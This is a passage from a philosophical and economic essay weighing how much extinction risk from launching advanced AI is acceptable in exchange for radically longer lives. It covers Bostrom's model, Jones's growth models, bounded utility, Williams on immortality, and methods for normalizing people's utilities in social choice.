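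Ben is also not much like the suffering creature, because his present life is worth living and no worse than Ana's. Chappell suspects that our sympathy for the creature may come from the prioritarian idea that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. That idea would favour a launch for the sake of people who are dying or in pain, whether or not they want to live for centuries, but it would give no extra weight to benefits for a healthy person who does.

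The stakes also differ. Chappell starts with resources that nobody owns, to set aside objections about rights. He then considers a harder case, in which humanity would have no future generations anyway and could end itself a few years early to relieve the creature's remaining agony. He finds the utilitarian answer "much less obviously correct" there, though still defensible. The launch puts both everyone alive and future generations at risk, and it does so for a benefit rather than for relief from torture.

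Another advantage of resources over lives is that people can divide them. Shulman and Bostrom propose giving 99.99% of resources to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. By the utilitarian standard, this is about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. By an ordinary human standard, it might be at least 90% as good as humans keeping everything, if advanced AI has made the world astronomically rich. Ana and Ben can't make a similar bargain about the launch, because she can't keep a small share of safety if he gets the gamble he wants.

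### Children, strangers and the survival of humanity

When Bostrom posted his paper on an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, several readers complained that it left out most of what people care about, including whether their children have happy lives and whether humanity continues. One critic wrote that concern for people who exist now does not imply indifference to those who come later, because existing people care about the future themselves.

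Bostrom expects people's concern for their relatives to roughly cancel out, because a grandmother might prefer a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while the grandchildren might prefer an earlier one for hers. This seems about right for people who are alive now. Suppose Ana has a young daughter with 70 years ahead of her. A successful launch would still multiply the daughter's expected years by 20, and Bostrom's method of counting would then justify a risk of up to 95%. Loving her daughter would therefore not make Ana much more cautious.

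Concern for future generations does not cancel out in this way, since extinction would prevent them from existing and a successful launch need not make them any better off than they would have been. Suppose that a person values the continuation of humanity at h, measured in units of their own ordinary life, and that this value is the same with or without successful AI. Holding off is then worth 1 + h to them, success is worth V + h, and extinction is worth 0. Their cutoff becomes

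(V − 1)/(V + h).

With Bostrom's V of 35, the results are as follows.

| Value of humanity's survival, in ordinary lives (h) | Cutoff |
|---|---|
| 0 | 97% |
| 1 | 94% |
| 10 | 76% |
| 100 | 25% |
| 1,000 | 3% |

Only a strong concern for humanity changes the answer much. Somebody who would give up their own life to save humanity from certain extinction, but not to reduce a smaller risk, has an h of about 1 and would still accept a 94% risk. For the cutoff to fall to Ana's 1%, h would have to be about 3,400. A planner who knows only that Ana's cutoff is 1% can't tell whether she thinks little of living to 1,400 or would love to but cares enormously about the people who would come after her.

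The forum dispute therefore depends largely on how strong this concern is. One commenter thought it weak, because birth rates are falling around the world and most political argument is about people now living. The commenter also cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which participants who were asked the simplest version of the question did not judge extinction to be uniquely bad. The critic replied that almost any politician would call universal infertility a catastrophe, even if everyone then lived happily until death. Bostrom sided partly with the commenter, observing that governments spend much less on nuclear waste and climate change than on amenities for their present citizens, though he agreed that governments follow no consistent moral view.

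None of these observations measures h. A government might spend little on nuclear waste because it expects the waste to do little harm to future people. A couple who decide against having children may still be horrified at the thought of nobody having any. The politicians' imagined horror is also weak evidence, because it is a guess and because we can't infer from horror how much people would give up to prevent what horrifies them.

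The same critic argued that if earlier generations had reasoned in Bostrom's way, they would have accepted a gamble with a 5% chance of living for 1,400 years and a 95% chance of extinction, and we would most likely not exist. A defender of the person-affecting view can answer that people who never exist lose nothing. The critic saw this answer as a reason to reject the view, which he compared to being willing to kill others to survive. Other readers thought the comparison unfair, since many people hold person-affecting views out of altruism.

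Another reader drew a more awkward example from a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk in his model could also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. On that reading, killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years scores the same as a 97% chance that everyone dies. Either option gives an average of 42 expected years, slightly more than the 40 people have now. Most people would consider the certain killing monstrous. The reader added that the extinction gamble is worse in one respect, because the 3% who survive the killing could have children.

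Bostrom answered that two options can have the same score and still differ morally. Killing people chosen by lottery might be worse than allowing technology to progress, and some people object to outcomes in which a few live for centuries and the rest die. These answers are reasonable, but they rely on considerations that a sum of expected years leaves out, and Ana can appeal to those considerations too. She can say that the developers who launch the system would be imposing a deadly risk on her, not merely allowing progress to continue.

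### Consent and the small group

Haggstrom shares the complaint that Bostrom leaves out future people, and also objects that Bostrom counts well-being instead of preferences. One defence of Bostrom's approach would be that people are confused, and on reflection would want what his calculation favours. Haggstrom calls this paternalism. He accepts some forms of paternalism, but not giving people radical life extension when doing so carries a 95% chance that everyone is killed.

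Counting preferences instead would not by itself protect the people he is worried about, because an unnormalized sum of preferences is what gives the enthusiasts their power. His demand for informed consent does protect them. Requiring every person on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, which even he finds excessive, so he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. In the 99-to-1 population, the majority requirement would lower the highest permissible risk from about 99% to 4.8%.

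Haggstrom considers it shockingly elitist that Bostrom's paper does not mention consent. A forum reader raised a related point, that in the surgery analogy the patient's own preferences should settle whether to operate. Bostrom replied that an analysis of the risks can inform a decision whoever makes it. He also expected the actual decision about superintelligence to come from a process that was neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate. That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it does not show that the result would justify launching without consent.

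Requiring majority consent also has a drawback, because each person's answer counts once, however much they stand to gain or lose. A healthy majority could vote to wait fifty years, during which almost everyone who is now old or seriously ill would die. Those who want to count strong wishes in full can reasonably ask why the majority's caution should settle the matter for people who won't live through the wait. Haggstrom can reply that a vote to wait leaves the dying with the risks they already face, whereas a launch adds a new risk for everyone.

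He is also suspicious of Bostrom's disclaimers, and sees the restriction to a person-affecting view as a way to put forward a reckless conclusion and still be able to deny responsibility for it. The forum critic noted that the paper calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without adding that this holds only on one moral view. Bostrom responded that philosophers routinely work out the consequences of positions they don't fully accept, and that his earlier papers had done so for a view that includes future generations. The critic has a point about the wording, but the wording doesn't affect the arithmetic.

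*Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest commentary published by AI Frontiers in September, is a broader attack on the influence of utilitarianism at AI companies. The writers fear that utilitarians there would risk human extinction to fill the universe with blissful AIs, who could be real-life utility monsters. They see the term "super-beneficiary" as an attempt to make the monster more palatable, and they compare the 0.01% of resources reserved for humans to a terrarium. As evidence of the danger, they cite one researcher's estimate, from Andrew Critch at Berkeley, that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because AIs would be morally superior. They concede that perhaps none of the influential people they name would endorse extinction.

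The view they criticize differs from the case for longer human life and can even conflict with it. The utilitarians they describe add up the welfare of every being who might ever exist, so they would see extinction with no happy successors as an immense loss. Bostrom's model excludes future beings, which is why it can allow so much risk. A supporter of Ben could agree with the commentary that humans should not make way for happier machines and still want the launch.

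The political objection applies to Ben more directly. AI Frontiers' commentators say that a small group should not gamble with everyone's future based on values that most people reject. This holds whether the group wants happy AIs or longer human lives. The commentators recommend Eigenism, a theory that each person should care about others in proportion to how closely connected they are, so parents may put their own children first. Under this theory, Ana could put her daughter's safety ahead of Ben's hopes, and Ben could put his own friends ahead of her daughter. But a planner equally connected to both would still have to decide how much each one's wishes should count.

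## The case that longer life has limited value

Even a planner who counts everyone's gains in full can doubt that 1,400 years of life are worth 35 times as much as 40. If the value of extra years has a ceiling, a very long life is worth much less than it would be if every year counted equally. Economists routinely assume such a ceiling for wealth. But when the benefit is medicine that postpones death, a ceiling on the value of wealth does little to lower the risk cutoff. To lower it much, the planner needs a ceiling on the value of years.

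### A ceiling on wealth but none on years

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asked how much extinction risk a society should accept in return for faster economic growth. The answer depends heavily on how quickly additional consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a coefficient of relative risk aversion, γ (gamma). In his model, the utility of a year in which a person consumes an amount c is

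u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ),

where death has a utility of 0 and ū is a constant that makes life better than death. When γ is above 1, the second term is negative and shrinks towards zero as c grows. The utility of a year can then approach ū but never pass it.

Jones values a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times the average American's yearly consumption today of $40,000. If γ is 2 and c is measured in multiples of that average, then ū is 7 and the utility of a year is 7 − 1/c. An average year now has a utility of 6. Doubling consumption raises that to 6.5, doubling it again raises it to 6.75, and infinite consumption would raise it only to 7, about a sixth more than now. If γ is exactly 1, the formula is ū + log c instead, so every doubling adds the same amount and utility has no upper limit.

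This difference greatly changes the best policy. In the simplest version of the model, AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year and carries a 1% risk of extinction each year it runs. If γ is 1, the best policy is to run AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction for a 55-fold rise in consumption. If γ is 2, it is to stop after four and a half years, at a total extinction risk of 4%. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, a 2024 article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, Jones suggested that the entrepreneurs who design AI may tolerate more risk than the average person.

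A second version is closer to Ana and Ben's choice. Society either launches AI once, with some probability that it kills everyone immediately, or does without it. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people die at a rate of 1% a year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. The cutoff is again 1 − 1/V, where V is now the ratio of total welfare after a successful launch to total welfare without AI. Jones calculates the cutoff for AI that raises growth to 10% a year and for AI that makes consumption infinite immediately, each with and without halving the death rate.

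| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

With γ at 2, infinite wealth justifies a risk of only 7.1%. The figure would be 14% if consumption otherwise stayed at today's level, because infinite wealth would raise the value of a year of life from 6 to 7, but ordinary growth would deliver half of that gain anyway. With γ at 1 or below, infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction, a result that Jones finds unappealing.

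Halving the death rate raises the cutoff for acceptable extinction risk from 4.9% to 29%. Lifetime welfare in the model is a sum over years, so a limit on how good each year can be doesn't limit the value of adding more years; only discounting does. At Jones's net discount rate of 1% a year, a life with a 1% death rate is worth 1/(0.01 + 0.01), or 50 present years, and a life with a 0.5% death rate is worth about 67. The second life is worth 4/3 as much as the first, which gives a cutoff of 25% before counting any gains in income. Jones describes lower mortality and extinction risk as "in the same units".

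He then gives the future more weight by lowering the net discount rate to −0.45%, which can be negative because it is net of the birth rate. Adding the death rate gives 0.55% a year without AI and 0.05% with it, so a successful launch multiplies the value of the future by about 11. The cutoff rises above 90%, even with γ at 3. If AI brings infinite consumption but leaves mortality unchanged, the same change in discounting instead lowers the cutoff to 3.1% with γ at 2 and 0.9% with γ at 3, because extinction now destroys a more valuable future.

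The cutoff of more than 90% is sensitive to Jones's assumptions. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), he adds up the welfare of everyone who will ever live and holds the birth rate fixed, so lower mortality also makes the population grow faster forever. In another example, where the same number of people are born each year and life expectancy doubles, the cutoff is 50% with no discounting. His summary of the paper in a 2025 talk, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, gives a cutoff of about 25% for halving mortality, even if society does not discount the future. The cutoff is the same if each person discounts their own future years by 1% a year, however much society cares about later generations.

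In every version, a chance of longer life makes a cautious society accept far more risk. A ceiling on the value of wealth therefore offers little protection against someone like Ben, who wants more years rather than more goods.

### Limiting the value of years

Each extra year can be worth less than the one before while the total value keeps rising without limit. Bostrom assumes that the value of a life rises with its length raised to the power 0.74, a typical estimate in health economics. In economists' terms, the curve has a γ of 0.26, applied to years instead of consumption, and the total has no ceiling because γ is below 1. Thirty-five times as many years are then worth 35^0.74, or about 14 times as much, so the cutoff is about 93% instead of 97%. Bostrom considers values of γ from 0.15 to 0.35, which would give cutoffs from 95% down to 90%. His own results are more cautious because he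 discounts the years before applying the curve.

He observes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them. Someone with his curve would refuse it too, because doubling the years multiplies their value by only 1.67. But that person would accept the same gamble with a 40% chance of death, which still seems high.

Discounting has a much larger effect. Bostrom considers a pure time preference, meaning that a person cares less about a year the further away it is. At 3% a year, even an endless life is worth only 1/0.03, or 33 present years. With his death rates, life without AI is worth 1/(0.025 + 0.03), or 18.2 present years, and life after a successful launch is worth 1/(0.0007 + 0.03), or 32.6. V is therefore 1.8 and the cutoff is 44%. This fits Bostrom's finding that, at the same discount rate and if waiting would not make AI any safer,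 it is best to launch immediately if the risk is 20% and never to launch if it is 50%.

Discounting limits how much future years are worth to Ben today, but it does not make those years any worse to live. At 500, he would care about his next year as much as he cares about next year now. A planner who discounts his later years at 3% gives almost no weight to what he would want then, and impatience is a weak reason to do so.

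A person can also have bounded utility because each year adds less than the year before. A simple formula for the value of a life with T years remaining is

1 − exp(−T/τ),

where τ (tau) measures how slowly additional years lose their value. The first τ years provide 63% of all the value that life could ever have, and the next τ years provide 63% of what is left. An endless life has a value of 1. If the alternative is exactly 40 more years, the cutoff is exp(−40/τ), which is 37% if τ is 40 and 67% if τ is 100.

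This is mathematically the same as discounting each year at a rate of 1/τ. A 3% discount rate corresponds to a τ of 33, for which the formula gives a cutoff of 30%. The 44% above is higher because the 40 years is an average under Bostrom's death rates. Some people die much sooner, and a person who values the early years most has more to gain from reducing that risk.

| How the person values years | V | Cutoff |
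|---|---|---|
| All years equal | 35 | 97% |
| Power curve, γ = 0.26 | 14 | 93% |
| Discounted at 1.5% a year | 2.5 | 61% |
| Discounted at 3% a year | 1.8 | 44% |
| Discounted at 5% a year | 1.5 | 32% |
| Bounded, τ = 100 (endless life against 40 certain years) | 3.0 | 67% |
| Bounded, τ = 40 (endless life against 40 certain years) | 1.6 | 37% |

These changes would remove most of a small minority's influence over the social cutoff. If the 1% whose V of 10,000 pushed the cutoff to 99% had bounded utility with a τ of 100 instead, their V would be 3 and the cutoff would be 6.5%, not far above the 4.8% that everyone else would accept.

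There is little evidence that people's utility is bounded. Bostrom uses an exponential curve like this one, with a τ of about 250, to check his results. He reports that such curves have some support in health economics but that power curves, which have no ceiling, usually fit better. The two give broadly similar launch dates in his model, but only because discounting has already reduced the prize to about 65 good years, too few for the ceiling to make much difference. Without discounting, a τ of 250 gives a cutoff of 85%. The people in the underlying studies presumably chose between ordinary lifespans, so we can't tell from their answers whether the value of life levels off after 500 years or never does.

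A ceiling on the value of extra years also does not limit how good each year might be. If life after AI were ten times as good as life now, a person who discounted at 3% would have a V of 18 and a cutoff of 94%. To keep the cutoff low, a planner would need a second ceiling, something like Jones's, on the value of a single year. A ceiling on the value of extra years alone would rarely make anyone as cautious as Ana. For her cutoff to be 1%, τ would have to be less than nine years, so that each year was worth about 11% less than the one before. Her caution more likely comes from something else, such as concern for the people who would come after her.

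### Boredom and the length of a life

Someone might turn down a risky chance to live 1,400 years because the later centuries would be worth less, or because they dislike risking the life they have. The British philosopher Bernard Williams gave a reason to think the later centuries would be worth less.

Bernard Williams's 1973 essay on the Makropulos case is named after Elina Makropulos, a character in a play by Karel Čapek. An elixir has kept her at the age of 42 for 300 years. She has become bored, cold and indifferent, so she refuses to take any more and dies. Williams thought her boredom was not just a result of her temperament. In his view, people have a reason to go on living because they have desires that are not conditional on their being alive, such as the desire to finish a book or see a child grow up. A person with a settled character has a limited number of these desires. If her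 character stays the same, she will eventually have done everything that could matter to someone like her. If it changes enough to give her new desires, it is unclear why the person she is now should look forward to satisfying them.

Defenders of very long lives have replied to both parts of the argument. In the 1990s, the American philosopher John Martin Fischer answered the charge of boredom by arguing that many pleasures are repeatable. A person may need to climb a particular mountain only once, but can enjoy music, food and the company of friends again and again if they leave some time in between. *Life in Over-abundance* (Bhattacharya and Simpson, 2014), a survey of the wider debate, describes the bioethicist John Harris's reply to the worry about changing character. A blind person who regains her sight may come to value very different things, but her wish to see is still rational. Harris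 thinks the same is true of a wish for a much longer life.

Repeatable pleasures seem a good answer to the claim that boredom is inevitable, but they are a weaker answer to the claim that value diminishes, because a person might enjoy a thousandth concert and still care less about it than about the first.

Even if Williams is right, we can't infer from his argument how soon the value runs out. If boredom took 300 years to set in, Ben could exchange 40 good years for 300, which would make his V 7.5 and his cutoff 87%. Williams also regarded death as a misfortune for anyone who still has reasons to live, so his argument supports extending life for as long as those reasons last. Boredom limits what a longer life can add, but it gives Ben no reason to turn one down, because anyone who became as miserable as Elina after a successful launch could stop extending their life, as she did.

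The philosopher Nicholas Agar has argued that the fear of death would dominate much longer lives, because people who no longer aged would have centuries to lose in an accident. On his view, no film would be worth even the tiny risk of dying on the drive to the cinema, so people would stay at home. They would also give up swimming in the sea, skiing and most of what makes life enjoyable.

Bhattacharya and Simpson object that people do not weigh everyday risks in this calculating way, and that even if they did, the fear would be unlikely to take over their lives. Agar's argument is also hard to reconcile with Williams's, because it requires the extra centuries to be worth a great deal. If additional years soon stop adding value, a driver with 1,000 years ahead has little more to lose in a crash than one with 100.

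### Full cups and fair innings

Bostrom considers a stricter limit, which he calls the "full cup" view. It compares a person to a cup that about seventy years of life fills. Dying before then is bad, but living much longer brings no significant benefit. If this is right, Ana and Ben would gain almost nothing from the extra years, because they can already expect to reach eighty. Their cutoffs should be close to zero unless AI also made their lives better. If AI made every year up to seventy twice as good, each of them could still accept a risk of up to 50%.

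The view also changes whose interests are at stake. A launch could deprive children of years that nearly everyone agrees are valuable, whereas people over seventy have little to lose or gain from a change in how long they live. Bostrom finds that accepting the view would make the best launch date significantly later.

Bostrom rejects the view that seventy years of life is enough, because he thinks it confuses age with the illness, loneliness and loss of independence that now come with age. Seventy years may seem enough when the eighties bring pain and decline, but it might not to an eighty-year-old who had the health of a twenty-year-old, and whose friends and family could also expect to live for a long time. He cites a study of hospital patients aged eighty and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in return for excellent health. The people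 who would make decisions on the patients' behalf underestimated how reluctant they were to give up time, and patients who were alive a year later would give up even less.

These patients were well past seventy and often in poor health, yet they still put a high value on another year. Their answers are good evidence against the view that extra life stops adding value at seventy. They are much weaker evidence about very long lives, because a person whose utility levelled off after several centuries would give the same answers at eighty.

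The fair innings argument, named after a batter's turn in cricket, uses a similar number of years to make a point about fairness. It holds that when there is too little treatment for everyone, people who would otherwise die young should come first, because they would miss out on a normal span of life. As Bostrom notes, living past seventy could still be a large benefit. If people normally lived to 500, a fair innings would presumably be 500 years. Harris, an early source for the argument, therefore doesn't contradict himself by also defending life extension.

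Bostrom tests how a planner should measure someone's share of life by imagining two people, aged ten and twenty, with a disease that will kill each of them at thirty. The only dose of medicine would let one of them live to fifty. Bostrom finds it implausible that the ten-year-old has a stronger claim merely from having lived for less time. Their claims are equal if we compare the total length of their lives, since both would otherwise die at thirty.

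The fair innings argument gives a reason to object to launching the AI if that means risking a child's first seventy years so that a seventy-year-old can have another thousand. But the argument is about who should have priority, and it does not limit how valuable the thousand years could be.

### What a ceiling costs

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) uses a story to illustrate a strange consequence of a ceiling. A dying person has a ticket from God that guarantees one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%. He then offers 100 years with a probability of about 99.8%, and keeps going, each time multiplying the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Every exchange looks like an excellent deal. After 50,000 of them, the person has a ticket for 10^50,000 years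 with a probability below one in 10^21, and almost certainly dies that night.

Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value such gambles has at least one of three unattractive features. Under a reckless theory, a person should give up any certain benefit for an arbitrarily small chance of a sufficiently large one. Under a timid theory, a person may sometimes refuse an improvement, however large, to avoid a tiny increase in risk. If a theory is neither reckless nor timid, it allows A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

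Someone who maximizes expected value is timid if the value they assign to outcomes has an upper limit, and reckless otherwise. Bostrom's power curve is reckless because ten times as many years are always worth about 5.5 times as much, so a person with that curve would accept all 50,000 exchanges. Someone with bounded utility and a τ of 100 would accept the first three and refuse the fourth. A ticket for 1,000 years already gives that person more than 99.99% of the value that life could offer, so they would not give up a tenth of a percentage point of probability even for an endless life.

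Many people will feel that refusing the fourth exchange is wrong. *Lifespan Dilemma*, an entry on the AI Alignment Forum, describes how much our judgment depends on the way the choice is presented. Near-certain death with a tiny chance of an unimaginably long life seems terrible when compared directly with a probable life of 10^(10^10) years, but if we break the same change into a long series of small steps, each step seems attractive.

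Beckstead and Thomas also argue that timid theories require implausibly extreme risk aversion. They doubt that the value of additional happy years is bounded, a view they credit Williams with stating in classic form, and they find a limit on the badness of additional years of misery even harder to believe. Someone who accepts the first limit but not the second might refuse a launch because of a small chance of extremely long suffering. In an unnormalized sum, that person could have as much influence as Ben, but in the opposite direction.

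Bounded utility could also be harsh on the people who benefited from longer life. Suppose a planner measured everyone's utility from birth, with a τ of 100. Giving another 40 years to a person who had already lived 1,000 years would count for less than giving one day to a newborn who would otherwise die. Few people who want their doctors to treat patients as equals would accept this.

Beckstead and Thomas show that reckless theories conflict with some very plausible principles about when one gamble is better than another. Such theories also rank any chance of an infinite benefit, however small, above every certain finite benefit. Timidity seems much easier to accept in the decision about AI. A person with a τ of 100 would refuse further extensions at an added risk of 0.1% only once they had about 700 years ahead of them. Someone with 40 years left would still accept a 67% risk for an endless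 life, which is hardly timid in the ordinary sense.

Even if a planner gives the reckless view little weight, that view can still determine how much risk the planner accepts. Suppose the planner is 99% confident that success is worth 1.6 ordinary lives and thinks there is a 1% chance that it is worth 10,000. The average is about 102, which gives a cutoff of 99%. The arithmetic is the same as for a population in which 1% of people have a V of 10,000, with an unlikely theory in place of the unusual people. Beckstead and Thomas argue more generally that anyone who handles uncertainty about values by maximizing expected utility must be reckless if they think there is any chance that recklessness is right.

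### How high each ceiling stands

A ceiling on everyone's utility rules out an infinite V, but not a very large one. Bounded utility is compatible with Ben's cutoff of 99% if his τ is about 4,000 years, and with a V of 10,000 if τ is about 400,000 years. People with the longer τ would eventually refuse the devil's exchanges, as bounded utility requires, but they could still push the social cutoff to 99% if they made up 1% of the population.

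A planner could prevent this by assuming that nobody's τ is more than 100. That would replace what Ben wants with a theory about what a longer life is worth to him. Williams's argument might convince Ben of this theory, but if it doesn't, the planner can hardly cite Ben's choices as evidence for a τ that they contradict.

Even when everyone's utility levels off early, the planner still has to decide how one person's ceiling compares with another's. Suppose Ben adopts a τ of 100, which lowers his cutoff to 67%, while Ana's stays at 1%. If we give both of their ceilings a value of 1, Ben's present life is worth 0.33 and Ana's 0.99, and the social cutoff is 34%. If we instead give both of their present lives a value of 1, Ben's ceiling is three times Ana's and the social cutoff is 51%. If we make Ben's ceiling 1,000 times Ana's, the social cutoff is 67%, the same as Ben's own. Ana's and Ben's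 choices fit all three comparisons equally well, as they did with their original numbers.

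## The case for putting everyone on the same scale

A planner can put everyone on the same scale by giving each person's worst outcome a utility of 0 and their best a utility of 1 before adding the utilities up. This treats Ben's best outcome as being as good for him as Ana's is for her. The planner has chosen to assume this, since it can't be learned from people's choices between gambles. Economists call the rescaling range normalization, and they call a ranking based on the resulting sum relative utilitarianism. In the launch decision, the rescaling removes nearly all of a small minority's extra influence, although the result depends heavily on which outcomes the planner includes.

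### The launch decision on a common scale

Normalizing a person's utilities means subtracting the utility of their worst outcome from each one, then dividing by the gap between their best and worst. Multiplying all their utilities by 100 beforehand wouldn't change the result, because the gap would also be 100 times larger.

In the earlier example, 99% of people have a gain ratio V of 1.05 and 1% have a V of 10,000. Everyone's worst outcome is death and best outcome is successful AI, so normalizing sets these at 0 and 1. Life without AI is then worth 1/1.05, or 0.952, to someone in the majority and 1/10,000, or 0.0001, to someone in the minority. The average utility is 0.99 × 0.952 + 0.01 × 0.0001, or about 0.943, without a launch, and 1 − p with a launch that has a risk of p. The social cutoff is therefore 5.7%, compared with 99% for the unnormalized sum.

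On this scale, the utility of a person's ordinary life is one minus their own risk cutoff. The social cutoff is therefore the average of everyone's cutoffs, as long as everyone ranks success first and death last. For Ana and Ben, that average is 50%. One percent of the population can raise the average by one percentage point at most, and an enthusiast whose cutoff rises from 99% to 99.99% has almost no effect on it.

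Range normalization also stops two minorities, one that prizes longer life and one that prizes humanity's survival, from largely determining the cutoff. It lowers the cutoff from about 50% to 5.7%, where it would stay even if the second group valued humanity's survival at a million ordinary lives.

Variance normalization rescales each person's utilities to have the same statistical spread, rather than the same maximum and minimum. If we treat death, ordinary life and success as equally likely, a majority member's utilities of 0, 0.952 and 1 have a standard deviation of 0.461, and an enthusiast's utilities of 0, 0.0001 and 1 have a standard deviation of 0.471. Dividing each person's utilities by their standard deviation therefore gives the two groups almost the same weight per person, and the cutoff is again about 5.7%. The two methods agree because both groups put ordinary life near one end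 of the scale, the majority near success and the enthusiasts near death, so their utilities have a similar spread.

### What the axioms demand

Harsanyi's theorem is compatible with any weights for a society's members, so a planner needs a further argument for equal weights on this scale. Several economists have found one by relaxing the assumptions of Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. Arrow proved around 1950 that no method of combining people's rankings can meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions. One of these, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, is that society's ranking of two options may depend only on how people rank those two.

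*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) uses a kindergarten example to show what is wrong with this demand. Under one option, four children get 1,001 toys each and a fifth dies of an illness. Under the other, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. If we know only how the children rank the two options, the first wins by four to one. To see that one toy matters less than a life, we have to compare both options with other outcomes, such as one in which one of the other four dies. Then an extra toy is a tiny part of the range between each child's worst and best outcomes, while the illness accounts for most of the fifth child's range.

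Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, weakened Arrow's axioms and proved that only one rule satisfies the weakened versions, which is to scale each person's utilities from 0 to 1 and add them. Their replacement for Arrow's independence condition lets society ignore only redundant alternatives, meaning those that everyone considers exactly as good as some one lottery over the other alternatives. If extinction and success are already among the alternatives, a launch with a 10% risk of extinction is redundant, because everyone regards it as a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of success. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) extends the condition to choices in which people may disagree about the probabilities, as they do about AI.

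Börgers and Choo reach the same rule from four demands on the rate at which a planner trades off one person's prospects against another's.

Under the Pareto axiom, if somebody wants a change and nobody objects, the planner should want it too. Separability allows the exchange rate between Ana and Ben to depend on what the two of them want, but not on what anyone else wants, so the planner cannot give Ben extra weight because his views are unusual. Invariance requires the rate to stay the same if Ben changes his mind only about a redundant alternative. Together with the first two axioms, it prevents the planner from giving people less weight because of what they want. Anonymity requires that it not matter which person holds which preferences. Together, the four axioms make every exchange rate equal to 1 on the 0-to-1 scale.

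Börgers and Choo say they are describing how a planner with these habits would behave, not arguing that planners should have them. Their proof also assumes more than six times as many alternatives as people, or about 48 billion for the world's population. They find such numbers reasonable, since there are probably more possible income tax codes than there are Americans. Peitler and Schlag need slightly more than twice as many alternatives as people, and they show that this is close to the minimum, below which other rules can also satisfy their axioms. Both theorems support equal weights on some very long list of outcomes. The 5.7% cutoff uses only death, ordinary life and success, which are far too few outcomes for either proof.

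Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, add one axiom to Harsanyi's. They measure the strength of a preference by probability. If swapping one option for another is as good for Ana as a ten-percentage-point increase in her chance of getting her best outcome instead of her worst, her preference has a strength of 0.1. Their impartiality axiom covers cases where two people have opposite preferences between two options and everyone else is indifferent. If the two preferences are equally strong, society must be indifferent between the options. Everyone's normalized utilities therefore have equal weight.

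The conclusion of this argument depends almost entirely on how strength is measured, which is decided before the axiom is applied. If we measured strength in ordinary lives instead, the same demand for impartiality would lead to the unnormalized sum and a cutoff of 99%. Karni and Weymark acknowledge that their measure is a moral judgment. It treats people as if they all had the same capacity for well-being "even if they do not", and they cite the economist Lionel Robbins, who wrote in 1938 that this assumption rests on ethics rather than science.

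### Equal range or equal variance

In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (2020), Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord ask which scale gives everyone an equal say. They write mainly about a person who is unsure which moral theory is true and wants to give each theory fair influence, but they think their arguments are also relevant to comparisons between people.

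The first argument for giving everyone's utilities equal variance starts with a person who is indifferent between all the options and so has no influence on the decision. The further a person's utilities are from complete indifference, the more say that person has. If we plot the utilities as a point in a space with one dimension for each option, the straight-line distance to the nearest point where all the utilities are equal is proportional to their standard deviation. Giving people an equal say therefore means giving their utilities equal variance. Measuring distance by the largest deviation alone leads to range normalization instead.

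The second argument is based on voting power. Suppose we add a tiny amount of weight to one person's side without knowing what anybody else wants. People have an equal say if the expected improvement for that person, measured on the scale the planner uses to decide, is the same whoever we choose. Variance normalization is the only method that passes this test. A different method passes if we count only how often the extra weight would change the decision, and not how much the change would matter.

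Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord also give a counterexample to range normalization. Sophie is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism whose best possible outcome is ten billion happy lives and whose worst is ten billion lives of agony. Her remaining 1% is in a theory that classes every act as either permitted or forbidden, and forbids all lies. A murderer comes to her door, and she could save her family by lying. Range normalization makes one lie as bad on the second theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the first, so she should not lie, even though she is only 1% confident in the theory that forbids it. In the same way, a person who sorted all possible futures into acceptable and unacceptable would have great influence over every decision that affected which kind came about.

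Stuart Armstrong, who worked on the problem with the three of them, came to a different view. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison* (2018), he calls range normalization the dumbest of the methods but finds that it has the best formal properties. In particular, duplicating an option does not change it, whereas variance normalization depends on how many options there are of each kind. If we listed ten ways for AI to kill everyone as separate outcomes, variance normalization would raise the cutoff from 5.7% to 6.0%, even though all ten are equally bad for everybody.

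Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord weight outcomes by their probability, which avoids counting duplicates but makes the result depend on the probabilities. Suppose that success has a one in a thousand chance, and that ordinary life and death are equally likely otherwise. An enthusiast then sees one rare outcome as wonderful and the others as close to worthless. Variance normalization has to stretch the enthusiast's scale a great deal to give it the usual spread, so each enthusiast counts about 15 times as much as a member of the majority. The cutoff rises to 17%, while range normalization still gives 5.7%.

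The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Andrew Sepielli have both objected that the best and worst outcomes are not special. Sen pointed out that we could equally set the worst outcome at 0 and make each person's utilities add up to 1. Sepielli asked why we shouldn't equalize the distance between the average outcome and the best. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord reply that both alternatives treat mirror-image views unequally. They would give a person for whom most outcomes are good and a few are terrible a different weight from a person for whom most are bad and a few are wonderful.

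With our three outcomes, taken as equally likely, the choice between these methods hardly matters:

| Method | Social cutoff |
|---|---|
| No normalization, ordinary life worth 1 to everyone | 99% |
| Worst outcome 0, utilities add up to 1 | 6.6% |
| Equal range | 5.7% |
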